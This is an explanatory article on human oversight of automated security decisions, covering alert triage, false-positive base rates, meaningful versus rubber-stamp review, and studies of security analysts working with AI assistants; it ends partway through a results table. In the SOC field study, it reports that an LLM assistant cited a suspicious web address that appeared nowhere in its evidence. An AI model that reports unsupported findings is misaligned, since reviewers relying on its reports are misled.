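# Human Oversight of Automated Security Decisions: When Review Is Real and What It Means in Court

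## Automated security decisions and the people who check them

An automated security decision is an action that software takes or recommends against a person, account, device, message or transaction to stop intrusion, fraud or crime. Banks use such software to hold payments, email services to quarantine messages, employers to cut infected laptops off the network, and police forces to match faces against watchlists. Human oversight covers all the ways people monitor the software and can intervene in it. Human review is narrower and means that one person examines one decision. Organisations commonly say that a human checks what the software does. This can be true whether an analyst reads the evidence before anyone loses access or a manager looks at monthly totals.

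### From data to action

Every automated security decision starts with records. On a company network, laptops, servers and applications log sign-ins, connections and commands; a bank records its customers' payments. A rule or a statistical model then checks these records. A simple rule might raise an alert for any machine that contacts 250 others within five seconds. A model scores how closely an account's behaviour resembles that of stolen accounts, for example 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above a threshold set by a person triggers an alert. The system then acts, either immediately or after a person approves the action.

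Security teams often divide this work between two kinds of software. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, explains both. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects the logs and compares them with rules and a baseline of ordinary activity. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform applies "playbooks", which are predefined responses to particular events, such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a user's credentials. Alerts that need a person go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Its analysts begin with triage, sorting the alerts that need action from those that do not.

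Software can detect an attack and isolate the affected device in about two minutes. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file that fetched more code from the attacker. At 09:23:20 two detection engines raised alerts. By 09:25:02 the software had connected the alerts and chosen a response, and by 09:25:28 it had cut the device off from the network. No analyst did anything during those 128 seconds. Microsoft is describing its own product, however, and we can't infer the error rate from one success.

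Still, a human response is much slower. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. The attacker entered a database server at 03:42 through a username that had no password, and the first alert came at 03:44. An analyst recognised the incident and blocked the server at 07:11, almost three and a half hours later. By then the attacker had used the server to guess passwords on other people's machines.

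### Who pays for a mistake

A false positive is a harmless person, account or event that the system flags as a threat. A false negative is a real threat that the system judges harmless. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so the choice of threshold affects who is harmed.

| Action | Who bears the cost of a false positive | Who bears the cost of a false negative |
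|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | The user, who loses messages, files or income | The real account holder, and anyone the intruder contacts from the account |
| Device isolation | The employee who cannot work, and customers who wait for the service | The organisation whose network the attacker moves through |
| Message quarantine | Sender and recipient, who may not know that a message went missing | The recipient who opens the malicious message |
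| Payment hold | Payer and payee, for instance a tenant whose rent arrives late | The customer or the bank, whichever absorbs the loss |
| Watchlist flag | The person whom police or guards stop, question or search | Whoever the missed suspect goes on to harm |

An organisation that sets a threshold tends to bear the losses from false negatives directly, as stolen data or refunds. Much of the harm from false positives falls on people who had no say in the threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat regular user behaviour as an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. Colleagues who are repeatedly locked out will complain to the security team, which gives it some reason to reduce false positives, but an outsider whose payment is blocked has less leverage.

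The harm from a false positive depends heavily on whether the action can be undone. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposed framework for dividing security work between people and AI, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important single criterion for letting a machine act alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". A laptop isolated by mistake can rejoin the network within minutes, but a police search cannot be undone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that when systems pick out people for arrest and search, the harm can happen before a human assessment leads to the suspect's release. Some harm remains even when an action is fully reversed, since restoring a driver's suspended account does not give back the shifts they missed.

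### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. In security it is usually tiny, so even an accurate system can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a company scores 100,000 accounts in a day and intruders control 100 of them, a base rate of 0.1%. The system catches 95% of the compromised accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 compromised accounts and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless accounts, which is 999. Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *s* and false positive rate *f*:

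share of flags that are right = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same system classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 accounts correctly, so its owner can truthfully call it 99% accurate even though roughly ten of every eleven people it flags have done nothing wrong. Much of the confusion comes from two numbers with similar names: the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless accounts that the system flags (here 1%), and the share of flags that are false (here 91%).

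Even if the system caught all 100 compromised accounts, the share of correct flags would still be only about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would instead raise it to roughly 49%. In their survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson with formalising this obstacle for intrusion detection and regard it as a main cause of analysts' overload two decades later.

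Microsoft states that its automatic containment actions maintain at least 99% confidence, which it defines as precision, the share of flags that are right. To reach 99% in the account example while still catching 95 intruders, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless account in 100,000. A real product reaches that precision largely by acting on the clearest cases and leaving unclear ones to people. Microsoft calculates its figure from its own production data and its own classification of which detections were correct. Even if that figure is accurate, up to one automatic containment in a hundred hits the wrong target.

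Measurements from a working SOC fit the theory, but they also show that an alert can be technically correct and still point at someone harmless. Yang and colleagues classified 14.4 million network alerts from the Illinois facility, covering December 2020 to July 2022. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, and failed attempts for another 27%. About 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a scan by a security contractor. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Telling a benign trigger from an attack takes knowledge of the organisation that the alert does not contain.

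Software at the facility automatically blocked the source of 44.9% of the alerts, with no human involved. Its designers meant it to be conservative, but by the study's figures, nearly two in five of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. That left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. The facility was a single research site with an unusually open network, and a bank's numbers would be different.

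False negatives pose a separate problem for oversight because they produce no alert to review. In the worked example, a reviewer who looks only at flags would not see the five missed accounts. At the Illinois facility, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the researchers examined.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each action before it takes effect, which is usually called having a human in the loop. This is the safest arrangement for the person affected, because a mistake the reviewer catches never reaches them. It is also slow, since a reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 1,094 flags above would need about 91 hours to clear a single day's flags.

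Some products let customers choose whether a person must approve automated actions. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, documentation from around 2024, described settings that required approval before the software dealt with suspicious files. If nobody approved an action within seven days, it lapsed, as if an analyst had rejected it. Microsoft recommended full automation instead, which had been the default for most new customers since August 2020.

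Alternatively, the software acts first and a person monitors it, with the power to stop or reverse what it does. This is called "human on the loop", and the QNET isolation worked this way. If the person does nothing, the account stays open under approval but stays blocked under monitoring, and a harmless user has to wait for someone to notice. A time limit on the block, like the one in Microsoft's automatic isolation, limits that wait.

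People can also set the rules in advance and audit the results without handling individual cases, an arrangement usually called human in command. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that the machine may take quickly because someone can reverse them within a tolerable time. Blocking a network address with automatic expiry would fall inside it. Isolating a production machine that nobody has a tested way to restore would need approval. Whoever sets the rules influences far more decisions than any reviewer, including those about cases the system misses, because that person can change the threshold.

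A sample audit happens after the action has taken effect, and as the EDPS points out, people whose cases fall outside the sample may live with errors that nobody finds. Mistakes in rule-setting also last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules change, distinguishes triaging the alerts a rule has produced from narrowing the rule to silence false alarms, which changes the rule permanently.

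An organisation can use all three arrangements at once, and Ghanem assigns them to different people: an operator who approves actions, a supervisor who monitors and can veto them, and an owner who sets policy and is accountable for the outcome. The terms are not fully settled. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a level at which AI agents carry out defined tasks alone and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. Ghanem uses the phrase only when a person approves every action, so a company that says it keeps a human in the loop could mean either.

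### Meaningful and formal review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and uses them. Formal review exists on paper or as a click and has little or no effect on outcomes. The EDPS describes meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions" and contrasts it with a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". It calls oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". These are working definitions, which the EDPS expressly does not offer as legal interpretation. They fit a system's record better than a single case, because a reviewer who studies the evidence and rightly leaves a block in place has done a real review without improving anything.

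Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, take a stricter test from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. A question to a human counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to halt the process does not count. They call it "trivial monitoring" when a system asks questions but none of them is a real query. Their example is a route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or reject, when it could have offered a choice of several.

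The label seems a little harsh for security decisions. An analyst who refuses a suspension changes the result for the account holder, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping the machine a crucial safety role. But a reviewer who can only accept or reject the machine's proposal cannot choose a different response, and sometimes the right one is a forced password change or a phone call to the customer before the bank releases the money.

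The override rate, the share of machine decisions that reviewers reverse, can help distinguish real review from formal review, but interpreting it requires an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which again depends on the base rate. In the account example, a reviewer who judged every flag correctly would reverse 999 of 1,094, or 91%. If the system's flags were right 99 times in 100, the same reviewer would reverse only 1%. An override rate of 1% would therefore be expected with the more accurate system, but in the account example it would be strong evidence that review was only formal.

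These distinctions matter in court because a person can contest a decision only if they know about it, there are reasons for it and someone is answerable for it. A customer may take a blocked payment for a technical fault, and the EDPS notes that people are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them. If a reviewer clicks "confirm" without recording why, the only reasons are a score and a threshold, which may be too little for the person to understand or challenge the decision. Responsibility can also be divided among a vendor that trains the model, an employer that switches it on and an analyst who approves its output. In *When machines judge without knowing*, an opinion article for privacy professionals, Patel and Weinbaum ask who is answerable when an AI-assisted security decision goes wrong. Data protection law treats a decision without meaningful human involvement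 as solely automated, so what the reviewer actually did can determine which rights the affected person has.

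## What a reviewer needs in order to change an outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that suits the context. For example, if software suspends an innocent person's account, a reviewer can correct the mistake only if some available action would restore the account, they know that it is needed, they are in a fit state to take it, and they want to. The first three conditions are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, so a reviewer who had no way to see the evidence is not to blame for missing what was in it.

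Sterz and colleagues do not include competence and time among the four conditions because they treat them as factors that help or hinder those conditions, but an organisation still has to provide both. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they know what to do and that they have suitable means of overriding the system. Its cases come mostly from welfare, policing, medicine and transport, but the same failures are easy to imagine in a security team.

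### Power to reverse the action

An analyst can often close an alert without undoing what the software did. They might mark a suspension as a false positive while the account stays locked, because another team controls access and takes two days to answer. Or they might unlock the account, and the same rule locks it again ten minutes later because the activity that triggered it has not changed. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option", and give a malfunctioning stop button as an example. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, as when an analyst can release one customer's payment only by switching off fraud checks for everyone. The analyst has the power to release the payment but will rarely use it.

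A reviewer's formal authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

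Operators may also hesitate to override the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. In a security team, an analyst who unlocks an account that turns out to be stolen may have to explain the decision to an incident inquiry, while one who leaves a harmless customer locked out will probably hear nothing more.

### The evidence behind the alert

An analyst who sees only "0.87, unusual sign-in" has no way to test the machine's conclusion. The analyst could settle the question with login records that show which device the person used, whether they entered a code sent to their phone, and whether they had signed in from that city before. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer may need to understand a system's inputs as well as its outputs. If the software has merged the records of two customers with the same name, every later step in its reasoning can look sound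 even though it rests on the wrong data.

A written explanation does not necessarily give reviewers the information they need. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate. An explanation such as "new device, unusual location" could similarly mislead a security analyst, because it is true but omits that the customer has bought a phone and gone on holiday.

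Some errors never reach the reviewer. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual cases, since it may not detect that a case is unusual. If a team sends reviewers only accounts that score between 0.6 and 0.9, nobody will review a harmless account that scores 0.97.

### Competence, time and attention

Technical skill is only part of competence. An analyst may know malware well and still not know that the payroll department makes hundreds of transfers on the last Friday of the month. Reviewers must also know how to read the system's output and when they may depart from it. The EDPS reports that police and judges in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret the scores from a tool they use to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner.

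Time is easier to calculate. The worked example above produced 1,094 flags in a day. Three analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks would have about 79 seconds per flag. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a slide presentation for a Council of Europe justice network, describes "hundreds of algorithmic alerts per hour". At 300 an hour, a lone analyst would have twelve seconds per alert. Time pressure first limits what the reviewer can know, because nobody can read a login history in twelve seconds. In extreme cases it also prevents the analyst from intervening at all, because the chance to do so passes too quickly.

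Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying focused on the task. An analyst may lack it when exhausted at the end of a night shift, or when rested but doing work so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Reliable software makes this worse, because it is rational to turn to other tasks when the software is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the reviewer may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Telling people to concentrate harder is therefore a weak remedy.

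### Checking or clearing the queue

Reviewers who are rewarded for clearing the queue will rarely change an outcome, even if they have everything else they need. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A security manager who ranks analysts by alerts closed per hour creates the same incentive.

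The conflict can also come from the reviewer's main job. A fraud manager whose bonus depends on keeping losses down has a reason to leave doubtful payments blocked rather than look for false positives. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

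Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who feel accountable for their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only overrides require a written report, a reviewer who doubts they can justify one may let the machine's decision stand. Requiring a short reason for confirmations as well would at least remove that imbalance, though it would take more time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes reviewers more likely to have suitable intentions, though it cannot rule out bad ones.

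### When a person only completes the machine's decision

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automated but include a person as a rubber stamp. In one case close to security work, software analyses airline passenger records and social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to be a criminal. Police officers choose the score above which they investigate, and in theory they can ignore any individual result. Wagner argues that in practice they search whomever the system picks, partly because each search also tests whether the system works. This argument rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, which are weaker evidence than a count of searches.

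Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, including little time, poor qualifications, weak support, missing information and a system to which the operator must adapt. Heavy personal liability is another, because an organisation may have put the person there mainly to take the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how such a position can feel. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had such a choice.

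The last criterion is agency. Wagner says that operators should have the authority to change decisions and should regularly do so, and that an operator who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. This is too simple for security decisions, since even a perfect reviewer rarely overrides a machine that is rarely wrong. The EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed the domestic violence tool VioGén in 95% of cases. That rate justifies a closer look, but on its own it doesn't show whether the police were deferring to the tool or agreeing with it because it was usually right.

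The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should treat such a system as if it were acting alone and apply effective human oversight to it. Under this presumption, a bank whose analysts confirm almost every recommended block could not treat their confirmation as the safeguard. It would have to give them the means to question the recommendations or add another check. The EDPS does not say how much reliance counts as heavy. It presents the presumption as good practice and does not claim that recommendation systems legally count as automated decision-making. Wagner goes further, arguing that the legal rules for full automation should also cover quasi-automation.

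### Gates and switches

The person's position in the process matters less than these conditions, though people often confuse the two. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish positions by what causes the outcome. They call the human in the loop a "gate", because the process produces no decision without them, and the human on the loop a "switch". Software that waits for an analyst's approval has a gate, though on screen it can look almost the same as software with a switch, which might give the analyst fifteen minutes to veto.

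In their terms, a human overseer is a particular kind of switch, a person who is prepared for the role and able to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. Someone can therefore be necessary to every decision without overseeing any of them. An account suspension illustrates this.

| Arrangement | If the analyst does nothing | Role | When the analyst can help |
|---|---|---|---|
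| Analyst must approve each suspension | The account stays open | Gate | Before the lockout |
| Software suspends after 15 minutes unless the analyst vetoes | The account holder loses access | Switch | Before the lockout |
| Software suspends at once and the analyst can restore access | The account stays locked | Switch | During the lockout |
| Analyst audits last week's suspensions and changes the rules | The rules stay as they are | Switch | Mostly before future lockouts |

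Three analysts again face the 1,094 flags, 999 of them wrong. Under the approval rule, each analyst sees a score, has 79 seconds per flag and clicks "approve" every time. All 999 harmless people lose their accounts, as they would if the software had acted alone. Suppose instead that the software suspends accounts at once, and the analysts get the login records, the power to restore access and five minutes per case. Together they can examine 288 suspensions in a shift and, if they judge each one correctly, will restore about 263 accounts. The analysts help account holders far more as monitors than as approvers, although the software no longer needs their consent to suspend an account.

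They have also left 736 harmless people locked out. The person who sets the rules could do more. Baum and Laux call this role anticipatory oversight. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of harmless people flagged from 999 to about 100. If the stricter system still caught 95 intruders, about 195 flags would remain. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 16 hours, which three analysts could manage in a day.

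Baum and Laux distinguish real-time from later oversight by whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect. An account suspension does not fit this distinction perfectly, because it takes effect at once and continues to do harm until someone lifts it. Restoring the account after ten minutes does not prevent the lockout, but it still prevents most of the damage.

Their claim that oversight belongs only to the switch also seems a little strict. An approver who reads the login records and refuses unjustified suspensions meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that someone who runs a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They propose adding layers, so that one analyst approves suspensions and someone independent looks for patterns across all of them.

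### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If human oversight depends on so many conditions, perhaps lawmakers should stop treating it as a safeguard. Green (2022) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight any of these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

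A rule against solely automated decisions is the easiest to satisfy without protecting anyone, since an agency can add a person who clicks. The "meaningful" standard is more demanding. None of the seven documents defines it precisely, but Green finds three components in them and doubts each one:

- Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm. Most already can in high-stakes settings, and they often use the power badly. American judges, for instance, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention.
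- Reviewers must understand how the algorithm works. Studies have found that explanations do not help people make better use of predictions, and can increase their trust in wrong ones.
- Reviewers must not depend on the algorithm and must weigh all the relevant information. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify, and people give more weight to whatever factors the algorithm emphasises.

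Green's second charge is that human review lets agencies shift responsibility onto their staff. An agency can promote its algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then point to the staff as the safeguard when critics object. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective while also calling it only a "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the frontline worker, who did not choose the system. In Green's view, even perfect review would not solve this, because it would make a system that violates rights or expands surveillance harder to oppose.

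Green wants institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm for the decision. Some uses would be banned, and whether others are appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee this particular algorithm, first from members of the public and then from the practitioners who would use it. It would have to keep monitoring those practitioners after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the justification and could refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

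The first stage would suit a bank or an employer well. Before switching on automatic suspensions, it could test whether its analysts catch the errors. The second stage is harder to transfer, because a private company has no electorate and publishing its detection rules would help attackers. A regulator could perhaps review the rules in confidence.

### How far the objection holds

The best reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns people who lacked something they needed. Sterz and colleagues regard the research as mixed and argue against dismissing human oversight before establishing what makes it effective. They cite cases in which operators caught machine errors. Green concedes one of these cases, in which staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistakes. Green also proposes that agencies prove the value of human review before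 relying on it, not that they remove people.

Security work strengthens the reply because an analyst can obtain evidence that the software never had. Green, following the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, sees a paradox in asking people to check a machine that an organisation adopted because it outperforms them. That objection is persuasive when both judge the same data, but a security analyst can also phone the account holder or ask whether a contractor was scanning the network that morning. An analyst with 79 seconds and no phone number cannot do this, so the reply still depends on the conditions of the job.

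Later evidence favours Green's first charge, with an important exception. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Adding people made results worse where the AI outperformed them, but the combination brought gains where it did not. For a security team, this suggests using reviewers where they have knowledge the model lacks, such as whether activity has a legitimate purpose, and not having them second-guess scores they cannot improve. The Joint Research Centre's experiments also support Green, since the professionals in them did not correct for unfair recommendations.

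Support for the second charge has come mainly from argument. The EDPS now warns that relying on operators as a final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and recommends institutional review such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the legal right to a human decision has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency. It is less clear whether human oversight reassures people. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Green is also concerned about false comfort among policymakers, so this finding does not refute the charge, but it suggests that the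 people affected by decisions may be less easily reassured.

Institutional oversight needs evidence too, since a council can approve a report without scrutiny as easily as an analyst can approve an alert. Most of the research on reviewers has a limit that affects both sides of the dispute. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), the field consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little observation of people at work. Such tasks can show whether someone notices a wrong answer on a screen, but they seldom show whether that person would have acted on it at work.

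## How security analysts review machine verdicts in practice

In the worked example, three analysts had about 79 seconds for each of the 1,094 daily flags. With only two reviewers working seven hours each, that falls to about 46 seconds, which is enough time to open the record, look at the score and the latest sign-ins, and click a button.

Real investigations take much longer. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, timed analysts in a large university's SOC who had an AI assistant to gather evidence for them. The three who closed the most tickets (a ticket is the SOC's record of an alert) took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket. These times include interruptions, so the work itself took less. Even at 7.6 minutes per flag, the two reviewers would get through only about 110 flags a day, and the company would need 20 people to review every flag.

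Some SOCs face far larger numbers. The Illinois facility that Yang and colleagues studied logged 115 million alerts over four years, an average of nearly 80,000 a day. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21, and the two groups may overlap because the survey was anonymous. Nearly half of the survey respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some received more than 100,000 in SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst, or about five seconds each in a seven-hour shift. Analysts do not work at that speed, because the SIEM platform combines many alerts into fewer alarms and they choose which of those to open. A person therefore sees only part of what the detection tools produce.

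### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement that sets in when alerts keep coming and few of them matter. Ndichu and colleagues define it with three measurements: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of alerts left undecided, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what it can tolerate. Two reviewers who spent 7.6 minutes on each flag would leave about 90% of the flags undecided, so their company would probably meet the definition even if every decision they made was right.

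Alahmadi and colleagues recount how a new detection tool at the American retailer Target spotted attackers' malware in 2013 and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the attackers stole customers' credit card data. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this was not unusual, because frequent false alarms had made most SOCs wary of letting software act alone.

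The "99%" in their title is the estimate of one lead analyst, who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." One survey respondent put the share of real threats at 1 in 100 investigated alerts, and another put it at 50 in 200. The researchers also concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, like those at the Illinois facility. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts felt unable to switch the rule off. An analyst who has dismissed that alarm a hundred times will probably dismiss the next one without looking, and will nearly always be right.

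Fatigue can lead analysts to accept alerts as well as dismiss them. Ndichu and colleagues list habits that analysts fall into, including suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming the queue by severity and relying on the severity score that the tool assigns. A harmless person flagged with a high score then benefits little from the review. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks have a further reason to err towards suspicion. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most of these analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they forward a great many.

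It is less certain how much fatigue reduces accuracy. In a 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem, and much of the evidence for declining judgement is self-reported. Laboratory experiments give firmer support for a related effect. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes one in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. In another, participants trained on alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real, then all judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on the lower share caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. In the account example, only 9% of flags are right, so a reviewer's daily work is poor training for recognising an intruder.

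### Right verdicts without reasons

An analyst can reach the right verdict without knowing why it is right. In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from the SOC where they worked, in German-speaking Europe (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). The analysts had 30 minutes for all six cases and used their usual tools, without AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained their decision. They got 60 of 72 verdicts (83%) right, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60.

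One false alarm came from software developers' ordinary traffic. Eleven of the 12 analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one could explain why, and some confirmed that it had simply felt normal. In a case of real malware traffic, some analysts justified their verdict by repeating the name of the alert. Several complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in a database listing each machine's purpose. The three best performers compared these sources. Experience and confidence were poor predictors of the quality of an analyst's explanation. One of the weakest performers was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes.

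An analyst can unlock someone's account on a correct guess, but the organisation then cannot explain to that person why it was locked, and a colleague who reviews the case later cannot check the reasoning.

The exercise also roughly measures how reliably people judge alarms when they have five minutes. On the two real threats, participants were right in 19 of 24 decisions. On the four alarms the researchers graded as false, participants upheld the alarm in 5 of 48 decisions and skipped two more. Their everyday accuracy may well be lower, because they knew researchers would read their answers and a third of their cases were real threats, far more than in a normal shift.

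### An AI assistant in a working SOC

Many analysts now start from a verdict that an AI system has drafted. Two of the researchers in Banstola and colleagues' study worked as analysts in the university's SOC for 14 months and built an assistant based on a large language model. The assistant looked up the evidence for a ticket and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but it could not change anything in the SOC's systems. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

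The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 98 tickets (91%) but kept its verdict in 72 (67%). They deleted its recommended action in 34 tickets and never added an action of their own. A reviewer can therefore keep nearly all of the machine's wording and still overrule it on the point that matters to the person affected.

When the analysts disagreed with the assistant, they were usually more lenient. Of the 40 cases the assistant labelled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule, which looked for one way of connecting a private device to the internet. Such connections look suspicious in isolation but are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts had this context, which the assistant lacked. Analysts also closed as harmless seven cases that the assistant had labelled malicious. Banstola and colleagues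 considered one of these a clear error by the assistant and thought either verdict could be justified in the other six.

This review looks meaningful, but the published counts imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts and disagreed only with its other verdicts. They may have been right to accept them, but nobody re-examined the tickets independently, so the study cannot show whether a real attack was among them. For the same reason, the 67% measures agreement, not accuracy.

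Analysts barely used the assistant until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets with it in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four, although the researchers made other changes in between. By the last weeks, one analyst no longer worked tickets without it. The screenshots let analysts confirm a claim without repeating the search, which they could not do from text alone. In one ticket, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in its evidence, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. The SOC's managers had not formally approved the assistant, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made its users more careful.

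### Microsoft's randomised trial

A field study of this kind cannot show what the same analysts would have decided without the machine's verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this directly, using an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

The trial randomly divided 167 professional security analysts from outside the company into three groups.

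| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | AI verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the AI called malicious came first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the AI called malicious came first | Shown |

Each analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and not malicious, with access to screenshots, links and attachments. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. Because the AI had classified all 93 correctly, Bono introduced errors by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation for the wrong answer. Every queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts (four malicious and 19 harmless) and two with reversed verdicts (one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious). The aware group was told in advance that about 80% of the AI's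 malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct.

The results below are the share of decisions that matched the AI's verdict. The control group never saw that verdict, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer on their own.

| AI verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
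| Malicious, wrong (seeded false positive) | 54% | 48% |
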